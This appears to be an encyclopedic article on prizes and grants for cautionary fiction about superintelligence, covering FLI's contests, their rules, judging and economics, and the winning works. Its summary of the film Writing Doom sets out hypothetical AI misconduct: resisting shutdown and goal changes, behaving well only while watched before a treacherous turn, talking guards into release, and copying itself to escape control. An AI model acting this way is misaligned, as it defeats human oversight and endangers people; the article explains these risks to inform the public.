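# Prizes and grants for cautionary fiction and media about superintelligence

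## What these prizes and grants are and how they began

Since about 2019, some organisations that fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have also funded novelists, filmmakers, game designers and online video makers whose work warns that very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The main examples are two contests run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit: Superintelligence Imagined, which paid out $70,000 in 2024, and Keep the Future Human, which offered more than $100,000 in 2025. Other creators have received grants for work still in progress.

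### What the stories warn about

The danger in these works comes from superintelligence. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's brief for that year's contest, defines this as any AI system that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence could be one powerful system or many weaker ones working together, and it could arise when a less capable system improves itself. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only match humans across most cognitive tasks.

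Misalignment means that an AI system, without any malice, pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. Suppose a company builds a system whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. A weak system would just play chess, but a far more capable one could work out that extra computers would let it play more games and that it can't win any once it is switched off. It would then have reason to take over other people's computers and stop anyone from switching it off, although nobody asked it to do either. This example adapts a well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips. One of FLI's judges singled out a chess version of the thought experiment in the short film that won the 2024 contest.

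Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In its brief, FLI argues that if people create agents more capable than humans in every way, humanity "should expect to lose control by default", and that disempowerment or extinction could follow. Much of the public argument about AI risk is over whether loss of control is the default outcome. FLI took this claim as the premise of its contest, but also gave entrants a short list of counter-arguments because their audiences might be sceptical.

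### Who pays, and how

A funder pays a prize to an artist whose finished work is chosen by judges, and pays a grant before or during the work, based on a proposal. Contest entrants therefore risk their own time and money, and most get nothing back, while a funder who makes a grant risks paying for work that is never finished.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. According to its *Finances*, Elon Musk provided the seed money for its first AI safety grant programme, and it has since received more than 1,800 other donations. It accepts no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build AGI. Its largest gift by far came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks non-profits. FLI holds part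 of that gift as an endowment and still relies largely on the gift for funding. Its income in 2023 was only $624,714, including $600,000 from one person, according to the same profile. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. A contest with $100,000 in prizes would take up less than 2 per cent of that outreach spending, so FLI can run one without raising money for it.

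Buterin has since distanced himself from FLI. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, reports that he said in 2026 that FLI had moved from a wide agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy around AI. He had expected FLI to cash in $10–25 million of the tokens, but it realised around $500 million. Ergin reports the same disagreement in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy*. Neither outlet is a strong source, but their accounts agree. Creative contests are part of FLI's cultural work.

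The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a much smaller scale. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaker within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The fund aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and biological threats, according to the EA Forum's *Long-Term Future Fund*. Donors funded it and trusted a few managers to choose the recipients. Between 2017 and its closure in 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 each, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Most of the managers had other jobs. The fund preferred to rely on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, as its lead manager explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

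In August 2019 the LTFF announced a $20,000 grant for fiction. FLI ran its Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022, Superintelligence Imagined from May to October 2024, and Keep the Future Human in the autumn of 2025. In 2026 the LTFF closed, and other organisers opened several new contests.

### The case for paying for fiction

The 2019 grant went to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who wanted three months to find out whether she could write a novel about existential risk. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, expected many readers to find it surprising or confusing, and he explained his reasons at length in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), the report on that round of grants.

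He began with past examples. He thought *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction about scientific reasoning, had probably drawn more productive researchers into AI alignment (the work of preventing misalignment) than anything else. He also cited Ayn Rand's novels and the rise of neoliberalism, the myths on which religions and nations rest, and Francis Bacon's unfinished utopia *The New Atlantis*, which historians often credit with inspiring the Royal Society. He used the examples other than the fan fiction only to show how large an effect a story can have, and did not claim that their effects had been good. They are weak evidence even of the size of the effect, because he picked famous successes and had no count of the novels with a message that changed nothing.

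His account of how fiction works is more useful. A reader can pick up a habit of thought by watching a character use it, and a plot can show what happens to people who break a norm. New terms are easier to learn in conversation than in a glossary, and a concrete utopia gives people something to work towards together. Stories also reach people who would never read an abstract description of the same ideas.

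Habryka also listed fiction's weaknesses. It is bad at weighing ideas that depend on data, since novels by custom have no graphs or tables, and at precise technical definitions and dialogue with other researchers. People also reason better about some subjects at a distance from vivid examples. These are serious drawbacks for stories about superintelligence, where much depends on definitions and on how probable each step is. Habryka still thought that writing about existential risk leaned too far towards non-fiction, and he wanted to fund more experiments, though he said he might change his mind.

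His best example was a story that had drawn capable people into a small field. FLI aimed its contests at a much wider audience.

### The Worldbuilding Contest of 2022

FLI's first contest in this line asked for hopeful futures rather than warnings. In January 2022 it invited teams to design a future in which people had lived with AGI for at least five years and were doing well. Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional world in enough detail to set stories in it, and novelists and screenwriters often do it before they write a scene. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* explains that "depictions of the future in the media are overwhelmingly dystopian." FLI offered up to $100,000 in prizes and hoped that detailed, desirable worlds would inspire real projects to steer technology in a good direction.

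The ground rules set each world in 2045, with AI transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China keep a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. No major war or other global catastrophe has happened. FLI required each world to be plausible, meaning believable and internally consistent, but not necessarily the most probable outcome.

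Each team that entered wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure (such as a rise in GDP) for every year. It also wrote two pieces of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045, and made an original picture, video or piece of music. Finally, it answered a long list of questions, most in under 250 words. Several of these questions were about how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, how it had avoided an arms race, and whether one AI system was far more powerful than all the others.

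By FLI's count, 352 people from 44 countries took part in 144 teams, and 20 worlds reached the final. Mako Yass won first place. A team from two Cambridge research centres won second prize for a world called Meraki, which CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) summarises. In Meraki, a supercomputer under Antarctica oversees a network of AI systems, the Cores, that handle administration around the world. The Cores are too alien for most people to deal with, so friendlier AI systems called Avatars work among people as teachers, doctors and diplomats. A United Nations agency employs humans and Avatars to check that the central system takes many cultures and values into account.

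Other finalists imagined very different worlds. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner recommended one world that reads like a United Nations report and another in which a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives inside human bodies and improves their health. A Kenyan team replaced today's countries with "digital nations". Wagner was also a finalist. In his world, governments use prediction markets and new forms of voting to make wiser decisions, notice the threat of misaligned AI and agree on a plan to deal with it.

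Some readers objected to the rules as soon as FLI published them. They expected superintelligence to follow AGI within a couple of years and upend everything, so they thought no world with five years of AGI and a familiar balance of power was plausible. One of the organisers replied that the choice was deliberate, because FLI wanted to include AGI without so much upheaval that nobody could write about it, and that a very rapid take-off was not certain.

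One reader raised a different criticism that is harder to answer. The reader suggested that people asked in January 2020 for hopeful stories about the coming pandemic would write about a virus that spreads slowly and masks that work better than real ones. Policies drawn from such stories would fail because the stories wished away facts that nobody could change. The reader advised writers to keep the unlucky facts and let people's actions produce the good ending. This matters because FLI hoped to draw policy ideas from the entries. Meraki only partly follows this advice. In the story, people vastly increase funding for alignment research from the late 2020s, but the happy ending also needs that research to succeed.

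FLI had another motive, which is slightly at odds with its later contests. It worried that very vivid pictures of danger lead people to react to the possibility of a disaster, regardless of its probability, and to turn against the technology altogether. Communicators usually pair a frightening message with a positive one, and FLI felt that it had no good positive message about AGI. It hoped the winning worlds would provide some.

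In *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) announced that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would continue the hopeful theme with the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest. Its partners were the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health and Society, a group that works with screenwriters. Entrants had to write the pilot of a television series set in a future that most people would like to live in. FLI also made a podcast series, *Imagine A World*, about the eight winning worlds, and told listeners that it did not endorse any single idea in them.

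### From hope to warning, and the contests of 2026

Two years later FLI reversed the assignment. Entrants to Superintelligence Imagined had to help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" FLI also gave a new reason for the contest. It wrote that public debate rarely touched on the basic implications of superintelligence, and it wanted works that would reach people who had never met these ideas. This is consistent with its 2022 complaint, since cinemas can show many films about killer robots and still teach audiences nothing about a chess system that resists being switched off. But FLI no longer listed the worry about frightening people among its reasons. In 2025 it based its next contest, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, on an essay by Anthony Aguirre, one of its leaders. The contest asked for digital media that would spread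 the essay's ideas and move people to act.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have announced a new creative contest for 2026. The recent projects on its home page are an AI safety index, a declaration, an assembly and a campaign called Protect What's Human. The LTFF's managers decided to step back and close the fund because other funders had moved into AI safety, they had other work they valued more, and some of the unusual grants they liked best, including grants to individuals, were legally complex and exposed the charity housing the fund to legal risk. Its successor typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, about the size a novelist might need. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists advocacy among the work the fund supports, but does not list fiction.

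The contests that opened in 2026 mostly asked for hopeful work. Existential Hope, a Foresight Institute programme whose director was one of FLI's judges in 2024, offered $10,000 in each of two such contests. Existential Hope's *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026) argues that attention to what could go wrong is important, but that people also need a vivid, grounded picture of success because they won't reach it by accident. That contest was for young people, who took a short free course and then built a realistic world that AI had changed for the better. The other, a prize for memes and short videos that is open until 1 November, includes "Optimism & accuracy" in its judging criteria.

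Far more money came from outside the safety funders. Fortune (2026) reported on the Future Vision XPRIZE, a competition for "optimistic sci-fi" backed by Google. Its $3.5 million total is fifty times what FLI paid out in 2024. Filmmakers submitted a three-minute film or trailer by 15 August, and the winner receives $2.5 million in production funding (XPRIZE, *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*). The winner was *The Gifted*, whose trailer Google published on 28 September (*Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted*, 2026). Google sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in hopeful films about technology. FLI refuses donations from such companies.

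## How the 2024 contest was set up and judged

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened Superintelligence Imagined on 31 May 2024 and stopped taking entries on 31 August. The judges finished in October, and FLI announced the winners on 25 October. Entry was free and open to people of any age in any country, but every work needed an English version, and winners had to live somewhere FLI could send money.

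News of the contest reached artists and designers as well as people who already followed AI. Graphic Competitions' *Superintelligence Imagined Creative Contest* (2024) listed it for designers, and the Future of Life Institute's *New $4 million grants program!*, a newsletter sent during the contest, names three more outlets that covered it. FLI also ran an online space where people could look for teammates, and it let others hold workshops for entrants if they checked their plans with FLI first.

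### The question and the premises behind it

Each entrant chose an audience and explained superintelligence and its dangers to them. Entrants could use any medium, including physical ones such as installations, as long as the judges could view the work online. FLI expected videos, animations and infographics to do well, and said it would love to see more video games, graphic novels and fiction.

Parts of the brief were easy for anyone to check: Meta and OpenAI had recently reaffirmed that they meant to build AI more capable than people across a range of domains, surveys suggested that the public was worried, and experts had signed a statement on extinction and called for a pause. FLI also stated as fact that loss of control is the default outcome and that extinction could follow, though these central claims are harder to check.

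These claims don't quite fit FLI's own definition of superintelligence. The claim about control concerns agents, or systems that pursue goals, and assumes that they surpass people in every way. The definition requires neither, and a system that only answers questions might meet it. FLI treated superintelligence and superintelligent agents as the same thing, so an entrant who followed the brief closely could tell a story about a superintelligent agent without explaining why the system had become one.

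FLI also wrote that AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of "a system of this kind" by 2027, but added in a note that the prediction was for "high-level machine intelligence", which is a different term. The figure supports FLI's statement that superintelligence may come soon. But even if the two terms meant the same thing, an entrant who set a story in 2027 could not claim that researchers expected superintelligence by then.

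The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended eleven works to entrants. Three introduce superintelligence: a MinutePhysics video, a long post from the blog Wait But Why, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Five explain the risks and what might reduce them. FLI produced two of those five, and another is a TED talk by its president, Max Tegmark.

The remaining three, which FLI took from a blog post by Michael Nielsen, argue against the risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace looks for weak steps in the argument, including the assumption that very capable systems will pursue goals. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. David Krueger's 2019 list collects rules of thumb that might lead a sensible person to dismiss the whole case.

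FLI offered the three texts as objections to answer. Someone who found Zador and LeCun convincing could still enter, but FLI's criteria would have required their work to convey a risk they did not believe in.

### The three criteria

FLI's most important criterion was how effectively a work conveyed the risks of superintelligence, and an entry that was weak on this was "very unlikely to succeed". FLI judged effectiveness by whether the work suited the entrant's chosen audience, so a graphic novel for schools and a film for adults could both score well. It suggested that entrants research their audience, test a prototype and use the feedback.

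Judges also scored scientific accuracy and plausibility. An entrant could keep to the science of AI and its risks, describe a scenario that could happen in the real world, or do both. FLI included this criterion because people are unlikely to take an issue seriously if the work presents it unrealistically. That gives entrants a good reason to avoid mistakes an audience would notice, but much less reason to correct an overconfident date or fill in a missing step that most viewers would miss.

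The last criterion was accessibility and portability. FLI considered it a bonus if a work could spread widely without losing its effect. It suggested e-books rather than printed books, websites that work on phones, or versions in several languages. This favours short works that need no special equipment. One judge later took marks off a 34-minute film for its length.

The brief called for bold and creative work, but none of the criteria covered writing, acting, design or originality for its own sake. At least one judge gave marks for creativity anyway, according to his published comments. FLI said only that the judges voted across the three criteria and that the highest-scoring entries won. It did not publish weights or scores, or say whether every judge saw every entry. Reviewing 180 entries at ten minutes each would have taken one judge 30 hours, and one animated film among the honourable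 mentions lasted an hour and 20 minutes.

### How the rules shaped the entries

FLI wanted new material, so it barred anything released before the deadline. Entrants also had to keep their work from everyone but the judges for another eight weeks, until the results. This is a disadvantage for people who make YouTube videos, because an unreleased video earns no views or advertising money, and its references to the latest AI systems go out of date. The rules also made it harder to follow FLI's advice about prototypes, since entrants could test one privately but could not release it to see how the public reacted.

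Thirteen weeks is enough time to make a poster series, a short film or a small game, but rarely a novel or a feature film. Longer projects already under way could still qualify, because the rule restricted when a work was published, not when it was started. The anonymous maker of the 80-minute film had produced part of it before the contest opened.

Entrants kept the copyright in their work but gave FLI a worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to host and distribute it, even if they won nothing. After the results were announced, any work featured on FLI's website had to be free for its users to view, although entrants who wanted to sell the full version could offer a free demo. FLI encouraged all entrants to publish wherever they liked from then on. However, a book publisher or streaming service that insists on exclusive rights might turn down a work that FLI can keep distributing,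 so the terms are better suited to entrants seeking an audience than to those hoping to sell their work.

FLI allowed AI-generated material if it improved the final work. It told entrants to be "strategic" about which parts to generate and required them to disclose how and where they had used AI. This made it easier to enter for people who can't draw or compose music and can't pay somebody who can. FLI did not say whether judges should view a warning about AI less favorably if it was partly made with AI.

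Teams of more than five needed FLI's approval. Of the 13 works that FLI featured, one came from a team of six and another from a team of seven. A person could join only one team but could also enter alone. Each person could submit any number of works but win only one prize. Team members had to share the money, so five people would get $2,000 each from a $10,000 prize. People working on projects that need large teams, such as video games, therefore stood to earn the least each.

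### The nine judges

| Judge | Work in 2024 | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy Altmann | Chief technology officer of Creative Conscience, a non-profit that runs creative awards | Physics degree |
| Ben Cumming | Communications director of FLI | Studied at a drama school |
| Beatrice Erkers | Director of the Existential Hope programme | Former communications director of the Foresight Institute |
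| Alexis Harrell | Postgraduate student and communications contractor | Teaching fellow in AI governance |
| Justin Liang | Head of compliance for Google's hardware division | Leads a team on responsible AI |
| Sofia Pires | Writer on generative AI | Brand strategy at agencies including Ogilvy |
| Elise Racine | Doctoral student at Oxford and founder of an art collective | Teaching fellow in AI governance |
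| Emily Schwartz | Partner in a communications firm | Ran media strategy for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen |
| Nell Watson | Adviser on AI ethics | Wrote *Taming the Machine*, a book on using AI ethically |

The panel was much stronger on communication than on science, although FLI called the judges leaders in the science and communication of AI risks. Cumming, Pires and Schwartz had made their careers in communication, and Erkers and Harrell had also held communications jobs. Harrell, Liang, Racine and Watson worked on AI ethics, governance or compliance. Racine also made art, and Altmann worked for an organisation of creative people. None of the nine judges' biographies mentions technical research on AI safety or work as a novelist, filmmaker or game designer.

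These judges were well qualified to say whether a message would reach the public, which mattered most to FLI. They were less qualified to judge accuracy. None of them researched the technical questions that partly determine how plausible it is that an AI system could improve itself or hide its goals from its makers, and FLI does not mention any outside advisers. The lack of novelists and filmmakers probably mattered less, because the criteria gave no separate marks for craft.

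FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, almost certainly did not score the entries, although a launch notice in FAD Magazine calls him a "contest judge". He is not among the nine people on FLI's final list of judges. The judges' comments beside the featured works appear under nine first names, none of them his. Eight match the list, and the ninth, Eleanor, is presumably Nell Watson. Aguirre may have withdrawn, or the notice may have been wrong from the start.

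FLI's staff thus had one of the nine votes, though FLI also wrote the brief and the criteria. FLI seems to have looked beyond its allies for judges, since Liang worked for Google and the notice in FAD Magazine accused Big Tech companies of "blindly racing ahead".

### What an entrant could expect to earn

FLI advertised five prizes of $10,000 each. It was so impressed by Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* that it added a grand prize of $20,000, bringing the total to $70,000 across six works. Shepherd would presumably have won one of the original prizes anyway. If so, the grand prize gave her an extra $10,000 and left $10,000 for a sixth work that would otherwise have won nothing.

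*Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024), the Future of Life Institute newsletter that announced the results, reports more than 180 entries. For 180 entries, the advertised $50,000 averages about $280 per entry, and the $70,000 that FLI paid averages about $390. Roughly 3 per cent of entries won money. On the advertised terms, a person with average chances who spent 40 hours on an entry could expect about $7 an hour. Five people who each spent 40 hours on a joint entry could expect about $1.40 an hour each.

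An experienced filmmaker had a much better chance of winning than a beginner, so nobody could decide whether to enter from the average chance alone. Someone who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere would give up $2,000 by spending 100 hours on an entry, and would need a 20 per cent chance of a $10,000 prize to break even, which is about seven times the average. Entrants also couldn't work out their chances in advance, because they didn't know how many others would enter.

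FLI offered better terms to the researchers it funded that summer than to the artists. It had asked for proposals on how AI could help with problems such as poverty and on how global institutions could govern AGI, and it gave $15,000 each to 16 of the 130 entries. About 12 per cent of entries were funded, and the total paid out was about $1,850 per entry. The researchers needed only a proposal to apply, while the artists had to finish their work first.

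### Who enters, and who bears the cost of losing

Economists often model such contests as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the item. In a creative contest, the bid is the work that goes into an entry. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) models the quality of an entry as v × e, where v is the entrant's skill and e is the amount of effort they choose. The entrant's payoff is any prize money they win minus the cost of their effort, and the organiser benefits only from the best entry.

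They prove that when the best entry wins the whole prize, its expected quality is at least half the total expected quality of all the entries. The organiser gets no benefit from the rest. In a conventional tender, rivals bid for the job and only the winner does the work, so no work is wasted. A contest with a suitable minimum standard can still achieve at least half the quality of the best possible tender under common assumptions about how skill varies, and at least a quarter without those assumptions.

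In the same model, a single prize gives only the most skilled entrants much financial reason to try. Suppose that 180 people compete for it and that their skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best choice for an entrant with skill v is then to put in effort worth (179/180) × v¹⁷⁹ of the prize. For someone better than 99 per cent of the field, that is about 16 per cent, or $1,600 worth of work for a $10,000 prize. For someone better than 90 per cent of the field, it is a tiny fraction of a cent. Five equal prizes would give people a little further down the field a reason to try, but not the average entrant.

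FLI nevertheless received more than 180 entries, and some that won no money had clearly taken a lot of work. Perhaps their makers overestimated their chances, but many people also enter contests for reasons other than money. Riedl, Füller and colleagues (2024), in *Cash or Non-Cash?*, let more than 1,000 people in a non-profit contest choose between six rewards. Cash was the most popular single reward, chosen by 28 per cent, but 49 per cent chose one of the non-cash rewards and 23 per cent made no choice. In an experiment with gig workers who were focused on earning an income, the researchers found no interest in non-cash rewards.

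These results come from contests for ideas, which usually take far less work to produce than films or games, so they are only a rough guide to FLI's entrants. But FLI offered a similar mix of rewards. Besides the money, it promised to keep featured works on its website indefinitely and share them with its audience, including more than 43,000 newsletter subscribers. The seven honourable mentions received only this publicity. These terms probably appeal most to students, hobbyists and online creators who want a bigger audience, and to people who already share FLI's worries. Freelance illustrators who live on commissions have much less reason to enter.

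How a contest picks its winners also affects who enters. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017) compares all-pay auctions with contests in which more effort improves a person's chances but never guarantees a win, as extra tickets do in a raffle. The fierce competition in an all-pay auction draws a lot of effort from a few strong players, while the milder competition in a raffle-like contest attracts more people, many of them weaker. This uncertainty helps an organiser who wants variety, and FLI's contest had some of it because nine judges with different tastes had to compare films with posters and games.

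Chawla and colleagues show that an organiser that wants only the best possible single work should put a fixed sum into one prize. Five equal prizes make more sense for an organiser that wants several works for different audiences. The grand prize shifted the balance towards a single winner, but FLI added it after the entrants had finished, so it can't have led anyone to work harder in 2024.

The theory also overstates the waste by treating losing entries as worthless. FLI urged all entrants to publish, and a video that won nothing can still inform the people who watch it. Still, if the roughly 174 entries that won no money took 40 hours each, their makers put in about 7,000 unpaid hours in total, or three and a half years of full-time work.

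Grants would have moved much of that cost to FLI. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) models a funder with a limited budget who can offer researchers grants, prizes or both. In the model, prizes encourage researchers to be more ambitious because harder, more novel problems bring a greater chance of a reward. A funder who doesn't use prizes gets less novelty than is ideal. This is a weak argument for FLI's contest, because its criteria did not reward novelty. FLI gained more from comparing finished works before paying for any of them. It could also discover people with no track record, who might have struggled to win a grant on a proposal alone.

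## The works that won in 2024

Suzy Shepherd, who won the grand prize, was an experienced filmmaker but had made little fiction. She made short factual films for the BBC, the World Health Organization and NHS England, among others, according to *Suzy Shepherd*, her profile on the short-film website Shortverse. Her previous fiction film was seven years old. Her winning film, *Writing Doom*, runs 27 minutes and takes place almost entirely in one room, where five people planning a television drama try to work out how their heroes could defeat a superintelligence.

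### The argument in *Writing Doom*

The drama follows the British intelligence services about 20 years from now. Its executives have decided that the villain of the sixth season will be an artificial superintelligence, or ASI. The idea irritates Jerry, the head writer. Max, the newcomer, is studying for a PhD in machine learning and got the job because his fan fiction about the show was popular. Jerry and Max argue in front of Gail, a technology consultant; Anders, who studied international relations; and Mimi, who belongs to Generation Z.

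In *Writing Doom*, the writers first suggest familiar dangers, such as biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and chatbots that replace office workers. Max explains that none of these is a superintelligence, and that a real one would itself be the villain, not the person using it. One colleague thinks a superintelligence would be too easy to defeat, while Max thinks it would be impossible to defeat. He adds that one could arise once an AI system can write code well enough to improve itself.

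Someone objects that a machine can't want anything, and the others reply that a chess program needs no feelings to act as though it wants to win. They then discuss a chess version of the paperclip thought experiment. In the original, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make more of them. Max starts with Stockfish, a real chess program that no human can beat. He says its real goal is to raise its probability of winning as far as possible, though people may think it is simply to win. A far more capable system with that goal might take the world's computers and electricity to study more chess. Homes and hospitals would lose power, food supplies would fail and millions of people would starve.

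The example is easier to believe than the original because Stockfish exists, while the paperclip machine is hypothetical. When a colleague asks how much chess there is to learn, Max incorrectly replies that there are more board positions than atoms in the universe. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The number of possible games does exceed the number of atoms. The mistake doesn't undermine the argument, since no computer could study 10⁴⁵ positions either.

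Kinder goals lead to similar trouble. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer might take over every computer to test every possible drug. If its goal is to increase happiness, and its makers define happiness as dopamine, it might put a trillion rats in cages and feed them heroin.

The writers then look for ways to keep control. One suggests that such a clever machine would know what people meant. Gail answers that people know their genes "meant" them to have babies, but they invented condoms anyway. Its makers also can't simply train it to share human values, because they can only reward the behaviour they see. A system that behaves well only during training would earn the same rewards as one that always behaves well.

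Jerry would watch the machine and switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Max asks him to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and must hire an adult to help run it. Every candidate is cleverer than the child and knows the child is watching, so a thief will behave well until he controls the company. The child may even prefer the thief, because an honest adult wouldn't allow ice cream for dinner every night. AI safety researchers call this danger a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it.

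Another suggestion is to keep the machine on an underground computer with no internet connection. Max thinks it would persuade its guards to let it out, as Einstein eventually might if Neanderthals had imprisoned him. Gail doubts that anyone would isolate it, since companies are already connecting AI systems to the internet to make them more useful.

Finally, the writers play a game they use to invent plots, in which Team Human faces Team ASI. Team Human asks the machine to let people change its goal, and Team ASI refuses. One player compares the refusal to people's attachment to music. Human hearing may have evolved to pick out useful sounds such as rushing water, but nobody would give up music for that reason. To the machine, destroying people might be like cutting down a tree to make a guitar. Team Human then tries force, but the machine has already copied itself onto a million hard drives.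 Shutting down every power grid would require persuading the whole world to act at once against an enemy nobody can see.

When asked how the machine would kill everyone, Max says he doesn't know. He can't predict how Stockfish will beat him either, only that it will. But chess players start with equal pieces, while people would start with control of nearly all the power stations, factories and weapons, and even a far better player can lose after giving up enough pieces. The Stockfish comparison therefore proves little unless the machine can first gain control of those resources, and the story of the five-year-old shows how it could do so before anyone had a reason to fight it.

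Max also admits that the arguments are "really fuzzy" and that some of the best objections concern how an AI system comes to have goals at all. Nobody explores this, although much of the argument depends on it. For example, a chess system that stopped once it was almost certain to win would have no reason to take over a power grid.

Shepherd mixes these ideas with jokes, many of them based on the writers' misunderstandings. When one complains that a superintelligence can't initiate action, another asks whether it has ADHD. A comparison to a golem, a creature of legend that takes its orders literally, leads to confusion with Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings*. In *Artificial Super Intelligence*, a viewer who found the film on YouTube called it a comedy and recommended it to people of any background.

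Near the end, Max says that Western stories train people to believe they can win every fight, but in reality people sometimes just lose. Jerry rings the producers, who tell him to "drop the super" and write about ordinary AI. The writers decide instead to set the season in the present, with heroes who try to stop an arms race and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence before people understand how to control it.

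### How Shepherd wrote and tested the film

In *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), an episode of FLI's podcast, Shepherd said she set her film in a single room because she had little time between hearing about the contest and the deadline. To prepare, she watched two films in which people mostly sit and talk: *12 Angry Men*, about a jury, and *Mass*, in which four people discuss a painful subject around a table.

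She also thought big action scenes would remind viewers of *The Terminator* and make the danger seem silly. Her own fear had come from hearing clever people fail to refute the argument. She was especially shaken by a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and wrote the Harry Potter fan fiction that Habryka had praised in 2019. She joked that Max, who also writes fan fiction, was definitely not based on him.

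Jerry and Max are at opposite ends of the argument, and Shepherd described the other three as the battleground between them. She gave them different ages and interests so that more viewers could identify with one of them. Each character's interests also help them understand part of the problem, as a love of music does in the game.

Writing the script exposed gaps in Shepherd's knowledge. She had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject, but when one of her characters suggested turning the machine off, she began to wonder whether that would work. From then on, she had the other characters voice her doubts and read until she could write a reply. She also borrowed freely, taking the Stockfish comparison from a TED talk and another line from a forum comment that she could no longer find.

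She told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that one line in the grand prize winner came from the contest page. It is almost certainly Max's claim that humans "lose control by default" once they create something generally smarter than themselves, since FLI's brief uses the same phrase to state its central premise. One of her reviewers doubted the line, but she kept it and joked that he should take it up with FLI.

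A friend of Shepherd's who researches AI safety went through the first draft of the script in detail and asked for many changes. A week before filming, Shepherd showed the script to a second reader, who liked it but said that it missed the main point, the treacherous turn. Without that, the reader found the ideas interesting but not very worrying. Shepherd then added the speech about the five-year-old. She thought it felt a little shoehorned, but one of the YouTube comments that Pluimers (2025) copied onto his programming blog in *Writing Doom* calls it "a fantastic analogy", and two others mention the guitar. Pluimers chose the comments that interested him, so they can't show what most viewers thought.

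The second reader also objected to loose wording, such as a remark that ChatGPT wants to be helpful. Shepherd left it in because the character who makes it is not an expert, and the more precise version was starting to sound like a philosophy paper. This is a reasonable choice for dialogue, and Gail immediately corrects the remark, saying it treats a machine like a person.

Shepherd paid for the film herself and designed the set and props. She made a poster for the fictional show with an AI image tool and the design program Canva. She also asked the chatbot Claude how someone from Generation Z would say "you go, girl" in one word. It produced "slay", and the actress who plays Mimi said that was exactly the word she would use.

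She had doubts about fiction with a message, which felt like propaganda to her because she knew she could make an equally good film in which AI risk did not matter. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether she had considered adding a second machine learning expert who disagreed with Max. She thought it could work but would take up space, and that plenty of people were already saying there was nothing to worry about. The film has no such expert, so every objection comes from someone who knows less about AI than Max does. Viewers learn that experts disagree but don't hear an expert argue against him.

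### The five $10,000 winners

Effct, an American team of six, made *6 Magazine Covers from the Future*, a set of posters and a website. Each cover shows a moment in the rise of superintelligence as if it were already news, and the text beside it explains the danger and lists sources. A cover has room for little more than a picture and headlines, so most of the reasoning has to go in the text. One judge imagined the covers as social media posts, but people who saw them there could easily miss the explanation and sources.

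In *How AI threatens humanity*, the Canada-based YouTuber Dr Waku interviews Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They discuss the deliberate misuse of AI to do harm, misalignment, and loss of control. The video relies on Bengio's authority. Viewers who can't judge the arguments can see that a leading researcher takes them seriously, although other leading researchers, including Yann LeCun, do not.

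*Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?* is aimed at young people. Zeaus Koh in Singapore and Nainika Gupta in the United States made it for Young Asian Scientists, a youth-led studio. They use LEGO stop-motion, animation and short comic scenes to explain what superintelligence is, how people might reach it and what could happen next. They also present a golden age as a possible outcome and end with recommendations for viewers.

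In *The Great Plan*, by the German writer Karl von Wendt, a president announces a plan to a delighted crowd, but some of the people who have to carry it out begin to wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask questions. Von Wendt never reveals what the plan is. In his summary for the Future of Life Institute, he says the story is about people's inability to understand the decisions of a superintelligent AI. People obey the AI willingly, so unlike Max's machine, it doesn't have to hide its goal until it is strong enough to take over. Von Wendt also wrote the music and edited the work, which combines several media.

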